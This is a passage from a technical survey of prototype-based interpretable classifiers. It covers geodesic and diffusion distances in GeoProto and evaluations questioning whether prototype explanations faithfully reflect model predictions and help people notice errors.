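In a flat space the Fréchet mean is the ordinary mean. On the gapped circle, each embedding has a position between 0 and about 6.1, which is its distance along the curve from one end. The geodesic distance between two embeddings is the difference between their positions, so the Fréchet mean is at the average position, about 3.04, directly opposite the gap. The ordinary mean is 0.03 from the centre of the circle and almost a full radius from the nearest example.

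Geodesic distance also makes the choice of prototype much clearer. The average squared straight-line distance to points in the class is 1.93 from the point opposite the gap and 2.07 from either end. Measured along the curve, the averages are 3.1 and 12.3.

*Climbing the label tree* (2025), which trains encoders for medical images with hierarchical labels, computes the Fréchet mean in steps. The algorithm starts from a guess and draws an arrow for each example, pointing along the shortest route to it and as long as that route. It then moves the guess along the average arrow and repeats. If the guess starts at one end of the gapped circle, all the arrows point the same way and their average length is 3.04, so one full step reaches the mean.

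That paper works partly in hyperbolic space, a curved space with an exact formula for geodesic distance. The researchers could use this formula because they chose the space. An ordinary encoder's embeddings form a manifold of unknown shape, so distances along it have to be estimated from the examples.

### Classes in separate pieces

Geodesic distance does not solve the problem of several groups in one class. Suppose the earlier examples at −11, −10, −9, 9, 10 and 11 lie on a manifold made of two separate intervals, from −11 to −9 and from 9 to 11. No path connects the intervals, so the geodesic distance between the groups is infinite, and every candidate's total distance is infinite too.

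Replacing infinity with a large constant gives a usable answer, because the distances to the other group no longer affect the choice within a group. The best single prototype is then 10 or −10, which improves on the medoid's 9 or −9 but still shows only one of the two groups.

With one prototype per piece, the Fréchet means are −10 and 10. K-means with straight-line distance gives the same result because neither piece is curved. Curvature and multiple groups are therefore separate problems. The gapped circle needs a different distance, this class needs a second prototype, and a class of two separate arcs would need both.

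### How GeoProto compares images

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Geodesic Prototype Matching via Diffusion Maps for Interpretable Fine-Grained Recognition*, build a distance of this kind into a prototype network called GeoProto. They argue that straight-line distance cuts through regions without data, and that using it can match an image to the wrong prototype.

GeoProto first builds a separate graph for each class. It links every training embedding to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the class and gives each link the weight

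$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}\right),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the distance from $z_i$ to its $k$-th neighbour. This adjusts for density. Two examples 0.1 apart in a crowded region where $\sigma$ is 0.1 get a weight of 0.37, and so do two examples 1 apart in a sparse region where $\sigma$ is 1.

The next step is a random walk on the graph, which moves from one example to another with a probability proportional to the weight of the link. Let $p_t(i,u)$ be the probability that a walk from example $i$ is at example $u$ after $t$ steps, and $\pi(u)$ the share of time a very long walk spends at $u$. The diffusion distance, which Coifman and Lafon (2006), in *Diffusion maps*, introduced, compares where walks from two examples end up:

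$$D_t(i,j)^2 = \sum_u \frac{\bigl(p_t(i,u)-p_t(j,u)\bigr)^2}{\pi(u)} = \sum_{\ell\ge 1}\lambda_\ell^{2t}\bigl(\psi_\ell(i)-\psi_\ell(j)\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $\lambda_\ell$ and $\psi_\ell$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the matrix of one-step probabilities. With the second form, GeoProto can represent each example as a list of diffusion coordinates, $\lambda_\ell^t\,\psi_\ell(i)$, and the straight-line distance between two lists is the diffusion distance. GeoProto keeps 32 coordinates and uses $t = 4$. A coordinate with an eigenvalue of 0.9 keeps 66% of its size and one with an eigenvalue of 0.5 keeps only 6%, so the distance depends more on gradual variation across the class than on local irregularities.

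A new photograph is not in the graph. GeoProto finds its coordinates with the Nyström extension, a weighted sum of the training examples' coordinates:

$$\Phi_\ell(z) = \frac{1}{\lambda_\ell}\sum_j \frac{k(z,z_j)}{d_j}\,\lambda_\ell^t\,\psi_\ell(j).$$

The affinity $k(z,z_j)$ has the same form as the link weights, and $d_j$ is the total weight of the links at training example $j$. The formula is differentiable, so training can adjust the encoder and the prototypes through it.

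GeoProto places its learned prototypes in the diffusion space in the same way, then replaces each with the nearest training patch of its class. This is ProtoPNet's projection with a different distance. To classify a photograph, GeoProto computes the photograph's coordinates once in each class's graph, measures the distances to that class's prototypes and converts those distances into similarities. Each class's score is a sum of the similarities to its own prototypes, with nonnegative weights.

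### What the new distance improved

Jia and colleagues compared several distances on CUB-200, using a ResNet-50 encoder. They measured consistency and deletion, as in the AMP evaluation, and added stability, which is how often a prototype marks the same part after small disturbances to a photograph. A lower deletion score is better.

| Distance | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability | Deletion score |
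|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | 80.3% | 92.93 | 45.63 | 3.95 |
| Straight-line, with each entry rescaled | 82.3% | 93.23 | 46.43 | 3.35 |
| Diffusion | 86.9% | 93.34 | 46.84 | 3.13 |
| Diffusion, with normalised coordinates | 87.8% | 93.74 | 47.44 | 2.92 |

The diffusion distance reduced classification errors by more than a third, but it raised consistency by less than one point and stability by less than two. Rescaling the entries of the embedding alone, which does not involve the manifold, produced more than half of the improvement in the deletion score. The experiment is good evidence that the diffusion distance helps the network classify birds, but much weaker evidence that it makes the prototypes easier to interpret.

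The accuracy gain also depends on the baseline. The 80.3% figure matches the one Jia and colleagues give for ProtoPNet. In their later paper on AMP, they report 84.0% for ProtoPNet with the same type of encoder on the same birds, but a consistency of only 56.0. Differences in image preparation or measurement may explain this, so figures from the two papers should not be mixed. In the GeoProto paper, MGProto reached 86.2% without a diffusion distance, only 1.6 points less than GeoProto.

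### Diffusion distance and geodesic distance

The diffusion distance does not in general converge to the geodesic distance as the examples become denser, although Jia and colleagues state that it does and call their comparison geodesic. Coifman and Lafon explain that a geodesic distance depends on a single shortest path, whereas the diffusion distance sums over all paths of a given length and is therefore more robust to noise.

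For example, suppose two photographs have no direct link but share one neighbour, and at each step a random walk either stays put or moves to one of the linked photographs, with equal probability for each option. After one step, the diffusion distance between the two photographs is 1.32. If they share five neighbours instead, it is 0.50, although the shortest path between them still has two links.

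More data does not remove the difference. On the gapped circle with very many evenly spaced examples, the coordinate that dominates after a long walk is proportional to

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi s}{6.08}\right),$$

where $s$ is the distance along the curve from one end. Two examples a tenth of the curve apart differ by 0.05 in this cosine if one of them is at an end, but by 0.31 if they lie on either side of the middle. Equal geodesic distances can therefore give diffusion distances that differ by a factor of six.

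In *A Heat Diffusion Perspective on Geodesic Preserving Dimensionality Reduction*, Huguet, Tong and colleagues (2023) compared estimates of geodesic distance on the Swiss roll, an artificial data set shaped like a rolled-up sheet. The correlation with the true distances was 0.48 for diffusion maps, 0.50 for shortest paths through a graph and 0.70 for their own method.

Their method uses Varadhan's formula, which does connect diffusion with geodesic distance. If $h_t(x,y)$ is the amount of heat that reaches $y$ a time $t$ after its release at $x$, then

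$$d_{\mathcal M}(x,y)^2 = \lim_{t\to 0}\,-4t\log h_t(x,y).$$

The formula uses the logarithm of the heat at one point, whereas the diffusion distance compares two whole distributions. With a finite number of examples, $t$ can't be arbitrarily small, because the graph may then break into pieces. Huguet and colleagues therefore choose a moderate value of $t$ and add a correction.

*Beyond Euclidean Prototypes* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to medical scans, to mark an organ from one labelled example. The pixels most similar to the prototype act as heat sources, and heat spreads between adjacent pixels with similar features. The spread can mark parts of the organ that look unlike the prototype. But the method chooses the sources by ordinary cosine similarity, so a pixel in a neighbouring organ can become a source if it looks enough like the prototype.

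GeoProto gets its best result with a distance that is even less like geodesic distance. It normalises the diffusion coordinates with ZCA, which removes correlations and gives every coordinate the same variance. This largely cancels the factors $\lambda_\ell^t$, which were meant to give gradual variation more influence. GeoProto's accuracy is therefore evidence for comparing images through a graph, but not for geodesic distance in particular.

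### Shortcuts in the graph

The graph depends on straight-line distances, because these determine each example's neighbours. Suppose 100 examples lie evenly along the gapped circle, about 0.06 apart. With three neighbours per example, the links follow the curve. With four, the two ends are also linked, because they are 0.20 apart and the fourth-closest example along the curve is 0.25 away. This link shortens the path between the ends from 6.1 to 0.2, so the graph no longer shows the gap.

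GeoProto's graph for each species in CUB-200 must contain more points than there are training photographs. Each species has only about 30, and 30 points provide at most 29 useful coordinates, while GeoProto keeps 32. GeoProto also links each point to 20 neighbours, so with one point per photograph, each would be linked to at least two thirds of its class and the graph could capture hardly any curved structure. On Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs, GeoProto uses 768 reference points per class, although there are only about 83 photographs of each model.

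Jia and colleagues do not explain where the extra points come from. The points could be image patches or altered copies of the photographs. If they are altered copies, many of a photograph's 20 nearest neighbours could be copies of that same photograph. The graph would then mostly link rotated or cropped versions of the same image, with relatively few links between different birds.

Jia and colleagues note that the average path through a class's graph was 7.4 in their least accurate setting and 5.2 in their most accurate one. Shorter paths aren't necessarily a good sign, because shortcuts also reduce path length. With 30 neighbours, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 86.1%. Shortcuts might explain the drop, but that setting also used longer walks and more coordinates.

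### Comparing scores between classes

GeoProto gives a photograph of a gull coordinates in both the gull graph and the sparrow graph, then compares the resulting scores. For the comparison to work, the gull should be far from the sparrow prototypes, but the Nyström extension does not guarantee this.

Suppose the sparrow class has one important diffusion coordinate, which runs from −1 at one end of the class to 1 at the other, and the prototype is at 1. A gull far from every sparrow has affinities close to zero, so the formula above gives it a coordinate close to 0. Its distance from the prototype is about 1, while a sparrow at the other end of the class is at a distance of 2. The gull therefore appears to match the prototype better than the sparrow does.

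The usual Nyström formula divides by the total affinity of the new input instead of by $d_j$. Unlike the version Jia and colleagues print, it maps a training example to its own coordinates. But it places the gull near an average of the sparrows, weighted toward the nearest ones, no matter how far away the gull is. If those sparrows are close to the prototype, the gull appears to be an excellent match. With either formula, moving an input away from the class does not reliably increase its distance from the prototypes the way it would in ProtoPNet.

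Training can make the class scores comparable, because the loss compares them and adjusts the encoder, prototypes and last layer together. An accuracy of 87.8% on 200 bird species shows that the scores are comparable enough to classify photographs of these birds. Normalising the coordinates may help by putting the classes on a similar scale. Jia and colleagues do not report a test on photographs unlike anything in the training set, which would be harder.

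### The part a person does not see

In ProtoPNet, the similarity between a patch and a prototype depends only on their two vectors, while in GeoProto it also depends on the other training examples of the class. Removing some of those examples can therefore change the similarity between two unchanged images.

A person shown only a photograph and its prototype doesn't see these intermediate examples. The two pictures may look different and still match well because a series of similar pictures connects them, such as pictures of a bird turning its head. Showing that series would make the match easier to understand. The average path has 5.2 links, so this would take about four intermediate pictures, and they would show only one of the many paths that contribute to the diffusion distance.

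Jia and colleagues also display the five training patches nearest to a prototype under each distance. The patches nearest by diffusion distance tend to show the same body part, while those nearest by straight-line distance include more background and edge textures. These displays are more informative than a single prototype because they show which patches the network treats as alike. However, they include only patches from the prototype's own class, so they don't show whether a gull would match a sparrow prototype.

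### Turning an average into an image

Another way to examine an average is to turn it back into an image with a decoder and see whether it looks real. Xing, Zeevi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Deep Image Prototype Learning with Geometric Heat-Kernel Priors*. They group brain scans and simulated heart images without labels, and represent each group not by its mean but by the member with the largest total affinity to the rest, where affinity falls with distance.

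On scans from 185 people, the decoded prototypes were sharper and kept more anatomical detail than the visibly blurred prototypes from two methods that use ordinary means. This fits the view that such means lie away from real data. But each sharper prototype is a reconstruction of one group member's brain, so it should look sharper than a mean whether or not that person is typical. The methods also train the encoder and decoder differently, which could affect sharpness.

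Xing and colleagues describe their prototype as a discrete version of the Fréchet mean. But their affinity uses the straight-line distance between every pair of points, so it doesn't follow the manifold. With their rule for setting the affinity's range, the point opposite the gap in the circle has a total affinity only about 2% higher than the points at the ends.

A decoder's output is approximate, so a blurred image might be caused by the decoder rather than the prototype. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with ProtoFlow, whose encoder is a normalizing flow. Every step of a normalizing flow can be reversed exactly, so any vector can be converted into the image it represents. Each class has ten prototypes, which are Gaussian distributions with their own centres and spreads. ProtoFlow classifies an image by how probable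 its embedding is under each class's distributions, and it can display a prototype's centre or random samples from around it.

ProtoFlow classified 91.5% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, compared with 85.3% for KMEx. On CUB-200 it reached 50.6%, compared with 76.4% for ProtoPNet, but ProtoFlow was limited to images 64 pixels wide, while ProtoPNet used images 224 pixels wide. Many of ProtoFlow's prototypes were redundant. On CIFAR-100, discarding 90% of them, which leaves about one per class, lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

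The decoded centres depended strongly on the training loss. One version of ProtoFlow was trained with an extra loss term that encouraged it to give altered copies of an image the same class. Its centres decoded to images that roughly resembled birds or cars, but ordinary random samples from the same prototypes looked like noise, though samples taken closer to the centre looked better. Without the extra term, the centres were blurry and uninformative, while the samples were realistic and recognisably belonged to the right class.

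A centre and its samples can look very different, partly because few samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie near its centre. A reversible network represents a CIFAR-10 image with at least 3,072 numbers, so if the spread is equal in every direction, samples typically lie at least 55 standard deviations from the centre. Exact decoding shows what the centre represents, but the decoded image may not resemble the images the prototype covers.

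Carmichael and colleagues conclude that a single point can be seriously misleading. A person who saw only the centre would think the prototype represented birds well in the first version and nothing in particular in the second. Showing samples next to the centre would correct both impressions.

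## Whether learned prototypes explain what the model does

ProtoPNet's class scores are weighted sums of similarities to prototypes, so anyone with access to the network can recompute them. However, before the sum begins, the encoder determines which patches count as similar, and the explanation does not show how. A person also usually sees only about ten of the 2,000 prototypes in a ProtoPNet for 200 bird species. A separate procedure, which does not affect the score, draws the rectangle that marks the matching part of a photograph.

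### Similar to the network but not to a person

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that people can read ProtoPNet's explanations correctly only if the network scores two patches as similar when people see them as similar, and only then. They looked for pairs that the network scores as similar but people see as different, and for the reverse.

In the first experiment, they took correctly classified bird photographs and, for each, a prototype that matched in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then searched for small pixel changes that would move the match elsewhere. If $g_r$ is the prototype's similarity to the local vector at position $r$, $S$ the set of original positions and $T$ the set of target positions, the search maximises

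$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{r\in T} g_r \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{r\in S} g_r .$$

Hoffmann and colleagues altered photographs of birds, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range, which is too little for a person to notice. In one case, a head prototype then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head before the change. They show such cases for three different encoders, and the networks still named the right species in all the altered photographs.

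Such noise does not arise by accident, and a few striking cases do not show how often the attack works. The second experiment is closer to ordinary use, where images from different sources can differ in compression. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, saved the photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEG files, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixed collection. When they replaced correctly classified compressed test photographs with the uncompressed originals, the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, although a person can hardly tell the two versions apart.

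Compression was a useful clue because it narrowed the choice from 200 species to 100. Accuracy fell on the uncompressed versions, which suggests that the network used it. A person looking at two matching birds' heads would not suspect this, just as a person could not tell from the photograph of a carton whether a network relied on its watermark.

In both experiments, the similarity scores accurately reflected the model's computation. But a reader would be wrong to assume that a high score means people can see a resemblance.

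Hoffmann and colleagues present their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They found that training ProtoPNet on deliberately disturbed images or on altered copies makes it more robust but somewhat less accurate. They worry more about medical images, where few people would notice an absurd match, than about bird images, where one is easy to spot.

### When the picture and the weights disagree

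A prototype can look like one class and count as evidence for another. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, found this in a network that separates handwritten zeros from all other digits. They started from the 2017 design by Li and colleagues, in which a decoder turns prototypes into pictures, and stacked four layers of prototypes. They then copied the last layer's four prototypes into a simpler network with one prototype layer and trained everything except those prototypes. The simpler network reached 99.83% accuracy.

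One prototype decoded to a clear 0. The twelve test images nearest to it were all well-formed zeros, and the network classified them correctly. But when García-Cuesta and colleagues converted this prototype's weights into shares, 66% went to "other digits" and only 34% to "0".

This is possible because the weights apply to distances, and the last layer adds up the distances to all the prototypes. Suppose each embedding is a single number, zeros lie near 0 and 2, and other digits lie near 10. The network has prototypes A at 0, B at 2 and C at 10, and the lead of "0" over "other digits" is

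$$d_A - 2d_B + d_C ,$$

where each $d$ is a squared distance. Being far from A counts in favour of "0", so A's weight suggests that it stands for the other digits. Yet an image exactly at A has a lead of 0 − 8 + 100 = 92, and the network correctly calls it a zero. An image at 10 has a lead of 100 − 128 + 0 = −28 and goes to the other digits. A's weight makes sense only in combination with the other two.

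García-Cuesta and colleagues warn that a prototype may act as a decoy, looking convincing but functioning in an unexpected way. Their example is mild, since a 66% association is not strong and the other three prototypes may largely determine the classification. It still shows that a prototype's picture alone is not enough to tell which class it supports.

In another experiment, on all ten digits, they replaced the copied prototypes with random vectors and again kept them fixed during training. Accuracy was about the same, and the random vectors decoded to sharp pictures. The encoder had evidently learned to place images around the fixed vectors, and the decoder had learned to turn embeddings in those regions into pictures. Such a picture can be an accurate guide to the embeddings near the prototype, but it is not evidence that training discovered a typical member of the class, because the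 vector was set before training began.

Restricting the weights, as ProtoPNet does, removes most of the conflict between what a prototype looks like and how it affects the classification. García-Cuesta and colleagues recommend such constraints, or tools that search a trained network for contradictory prototypes.

### Texts that take no part in the computation

The text classifiers ProtoTEx and Proto-lm leave out the step in which ProtoPNet projects its prototypes onto training examples. They compare the encoding of a text with learned prototypes, then show a person the training text nearest to each prototype. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, point out that the prediction does not use the encoding of the displayed text. They measured the distance between that encoding and the prototype on two data sets and found a gap for every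 prototype in both models.

They also object that both models select the prototypes they display by closeness alone. A less similar prototype with a larger weight may contribute more to the prediction, as when PIPNet confused a crow with a raven.

A prototype very close to a real example would behave almost exactly like it, so a gap between the two does not prove that the displayed text is misleading. Closing the gap and measuring the change in accuracy is more informative. Koulogeorge and colleagues do this with Faithful Alignment, which moves each prototype onto the nearest training text, removes negative weights, and ranks prototypes by weight multiplied by similarity.

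Averaged over several tasks and underlying language models, accuracy rose by 0.72 percentage points for Proto-lm and fell by 2.94 for ProtoTEx. Some of ProtoTEx's losses were much larger: on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 63.1% with the language model BART, and from 66.7% to 53.0% with BERT. An accuracy of 53% is barely better than guessing, since there are only two possible answers. In these cases the original model must have relied on something that its displayed texts left out, either the exact position of the prototypes or the negative weights.

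A third model, ProtoPatient, has one prototype per class, which starts at the class mean. Its gap was smaller than the other two models' gaps, and Koulogeorge and colleagues suggest that this starting point is one reason. Their method raised ProtoPatient's average accuracy by 0.64 points.

### Where in the image the match lies

ProtoPNet's rectangle is drawn by smoothly enlarging the grid of similarities between one prototype and the local vectors to the size of the photograph, then putting a box around the highest 5% of the values. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, object that this treats each local vector as a description of the patch at the same position. In most of the encoders that ProtoPNet and its successors use, every local vector depends on every pixel of the photograph. Even in the encoder whose local vectors depend on the smallest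 share of the image, that share is about 70% on average.

A vector can depend on every pixel but much more on some than on others, so the box might be roughly right. Carmichael and colleagues tested this by starting with an image of random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels one at a time, from highest to lowest rank in the heatmap. If the heatmap is accurate, the prototype's similarity score should soon return to its original value.

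They compared the usual heatmap with the one from their own network, PixPNet. PixPNet takes its local vectors from an earlier layer of the encoder, where each vector depends on a smaller region of the image. An algorithm computes that region exactly, and the heatmap gives each pixel the highest similarity to the prototype among the local vectors that depend on that pixel.

| Encoder | Share of the image behind each local vector | Pixels restored, usual heatmap | Pixels restored, PixPNet's heatmap | Accuracy on birds |
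|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 84.1% | 13.0% | 75.3% |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 55.5% | 32.0% | 79.8% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 92.9% | 43.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNet50, third block | 69.8% | 97.8% | 72.8% | 76.6% |

In the first row, a local vector depends on less than a tenth of the photograph, yet the score recovered only after 84% of the pixels were restored in the order given by the usual heatmap, so the heatmap must have ranked many of the relevant pixels near the bottom. This is good evidence that the usual rectangles can be in the wrong place, although photographs that are half noise are unlike anything in the network's training data.

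The repair tends to lower accuracy as the regions get smaller. PixPNet's most accurate version, at 81.8%, uses an encoder whose local vectors depend on the whole image, so the original objection applies to it too.

Developers can keep their network and change only the heatmap. Prototypical Relevance Propagation traces a similarity score back through the layers to the pixels. In a ResNet18, 25.4% of the pixels had to be restored with this method, compared with 96.8% with the usual heatmap and 4.1% with PixPNet's. In the ResNet50, all of them had to be restored with this method.

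### How many prototypes guarantee a prediction

Even when the pictures and locations of prototypes are reliable, a short list of prototypes may not be enough to determine the prediction. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) ask how much of the computation an explanation must include to do so. They define an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about an image's similarities to prototypes that guarantees the same prediction for every image that shares them.

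One example of the problem is a network that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any part of the image.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
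| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor score is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal score is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation that shows only the strongest match would be "because of the royal's beak". A person learns from it that this activation is 8 and that no other is higher. But another image could also have an activation of 8 for the royal's beak, with 6 for the emperor's beak and 7 for the neck patch. Its emperor score would be 60 + 70 + 7 = 137, which is higher than 115. The same explanation would fit both images, although the predictions differ.

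Showing the two strongest matches solves the problem. The activation for the royal penguin's beak is fixed at 8 and the neck patch at 3, so the other three can be at most 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the activations are 3 for the emperor's beak, 3 for the back and belly, and 0 for the crest. The emperor score is then 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and the royal score 15 + 80 = 95, so the prediction is certain. The second prototype is evidence for the emperor, but it belongs in the explanation because its low activation limits all the weaker ones.

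Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of several image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. For each test image, they added prototypes in order of activation until the prediction was certain.

| Images | Prototypes needed, correct predictions | Prototypes needed, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8.8 | none tested |
| Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 |
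| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cats and dogs | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 217.0 | 352.0 |

Except on the digits, the average list was longer than the ten prototypes ProtoPNet would normally display. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual explanations for these networks are misleading, meaning that they also fit images for which the network makes a different prediction. Wrong predictions needed longer lists, so an unusually long list could be a sign that the prediction is wrong.

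The test is strict because it allows every combination of activations within the limits, including many that no photograph could produce. For example, no bird could have the best possible match to the heads, wings and tails of a hundred rival species at once. The averages therefore show how many activations are needed to rule out every alternative the test allows. They do not show that changing one of the 217 activations would change a typical bird prediction.

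Geometry can rule out some of the impossible combinations. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and a second prototype is 5 away from the first, the patch must be at least 4 away from the second. Its ProtoPNet similarity to the second is then at most log(17/16), or about 0.06, so the explanation can leave that pair out. With this method, explaining correct predictions on CIFAR-10 took an average of 6.6 patch-prototype pairs. On birds it took 671 pairs, and explaining wrong predictions took all 98,000. Removing any one pair from these lists would lose the guarantee, but a different, shorter list may exist.

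The length also depends on the network's design. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other types of similarity and compared five networks on the bird photographs.

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
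| PIPNet | 82.7% | 18 |

PIPNet's similarities add up to 1 at each position in the image, so a match of 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for all other prototypes there. Most of its last-layer weights are zero and none is negative, so only a few prototypes can affect any class. Soria and colleagues recommend such last layers to anyone who wants guaranteed explanations. The advantage varies with the data, and PIPNet's shortest lists for flowers still averaged 103 prototypes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) applies 22 automatic measures to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet and also favours PIPNet, finding it the most interpretable and robust of the three.

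Carmichael and colleagues shorten the explanation even more. PixPNet's last layer has no weights and adds up the similarities to a class's own ten prototypes, so ten numbers determine the class score, compared with 2,000 similarities and 2,000 weights in ProtoPNet. A person can easily check that sum, but it does not determine the prediction by itself, because one of the other 199 species may score higher.

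### What people learn from prototypes

A person may like an explanation but be unable to predict the model's behaviour from it, or may predict the model's usual behaviour but miss its errors. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured both preference and the ability to notice errors. (This is Sunnie Kim, not the Kim who introduced MMD-critic.) Nearly 1,000 participants saw explanations from ProtoPNet, from ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and from two heatmap methods.

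In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation but no class name. They picked the correct one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues present both figures as general findings about visual explanations, so the figures do not show that prototypes are worse than heatmaps.

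Participants still preferred a model with explanations, even though the explanations did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise the study's design. It covered only two prototype networks, both on the same data set, and used finely graded ratings, which people interpret differently. It showed ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can cover much more than the matching area. It also hid the activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, so participants did not follow the same steps as the network.

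The objection about vague rating scales could apply to the 60% figure, but not to the choice among four predictions, which has a right answer. Kim and colleagues hid the values when they simplified the explanations after pilot studies, and they tried to present each method as favourably as they could. A full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights. ProtoTree has up to ten decision steps, which pilot participants found overwhelming, so the main study asked participants to make only the last two decisions. If people need a simplified version, that limits how well the network explains its predictions.

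Davoodi and colleagues designed a study with six prototype networks, three image collections and workers recruited online. They replaced the rectangles with outlines around the area where activation is above 70%. In their first experiment, participants saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the one that better showed an identifying part of the object. This avoids rating scales and is a good way to rank methods. But a prototype can win merely because the other one is worse, and participants can choose without knowing what the network will do.

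Recognising a class from its prototypes is another task that people can do without understanding the model. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people guessed which of ten classes a set of prototypes came from, and were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. They judged only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class. A few clear prototypes are evidently enough to recognise a class, even if most of the others add little.

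Newer studies include tasks that depend more on the model. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people saw a prototype and a new image with four marked regions, and had to choose which region, if any, the model matched to the prototype. This directly tests the assumption that Hoffmann and colleagues questioned, that people and the model agree about similarity. But the task covers one match at a time, and someone could identify every match correctly without knowing how the model combines them into a prediction.

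*ProDG* (2026), which generates prototype images for an already trained model, showed participants a photograph with two explanations, one using the classes that the model activated most strongly and one using random classes, and asked which fitted better. It takes the results as a sign that the explanations retain information about the class. Telling a plausible class from a random one is much easier than telling a right answer from a similar wrong one, which was the difficulty in HIVE.

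Defenders of prototypes often appeal to how people think. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) argues that people judge a case by comparing it with a mental stereotype. If an explanation offers no prototype, they will imagine one, perhaps from biased assumptions, so it is better to supply one based on the model's data. This is a good reason to expect people to find prototypes natural and use them. But people who judge by resemblance may also accept a wrong prediction whenever the prototype looks similar enough, and HIVE's participants often accepted wrong predictions.

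Another response is to let people correct the prototypes. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users flag prototypes whose example patches seem to show two different things, such as a wing and a tail, and sort the patches into two groups. The method then splits the prototype in two, and users judge whether each new prototype is more consistent than the old one. This can bring the network's similarities closer to a person's, which the changes to heatmaps or weights would not do. But users are still judging how coherent the patches look, and a coherent prototype can have a misleading weight.

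Apart from the driving study by Vamshi and Yang, there is therefore little evidence that prototypes help people notice errors. None of these studies shows people class means, medoids and learned prototypes for the same model. A fair comparison would need to give each group the same number of images and ask people to predict the model's answers on new inputs, including some that it gets wrong.
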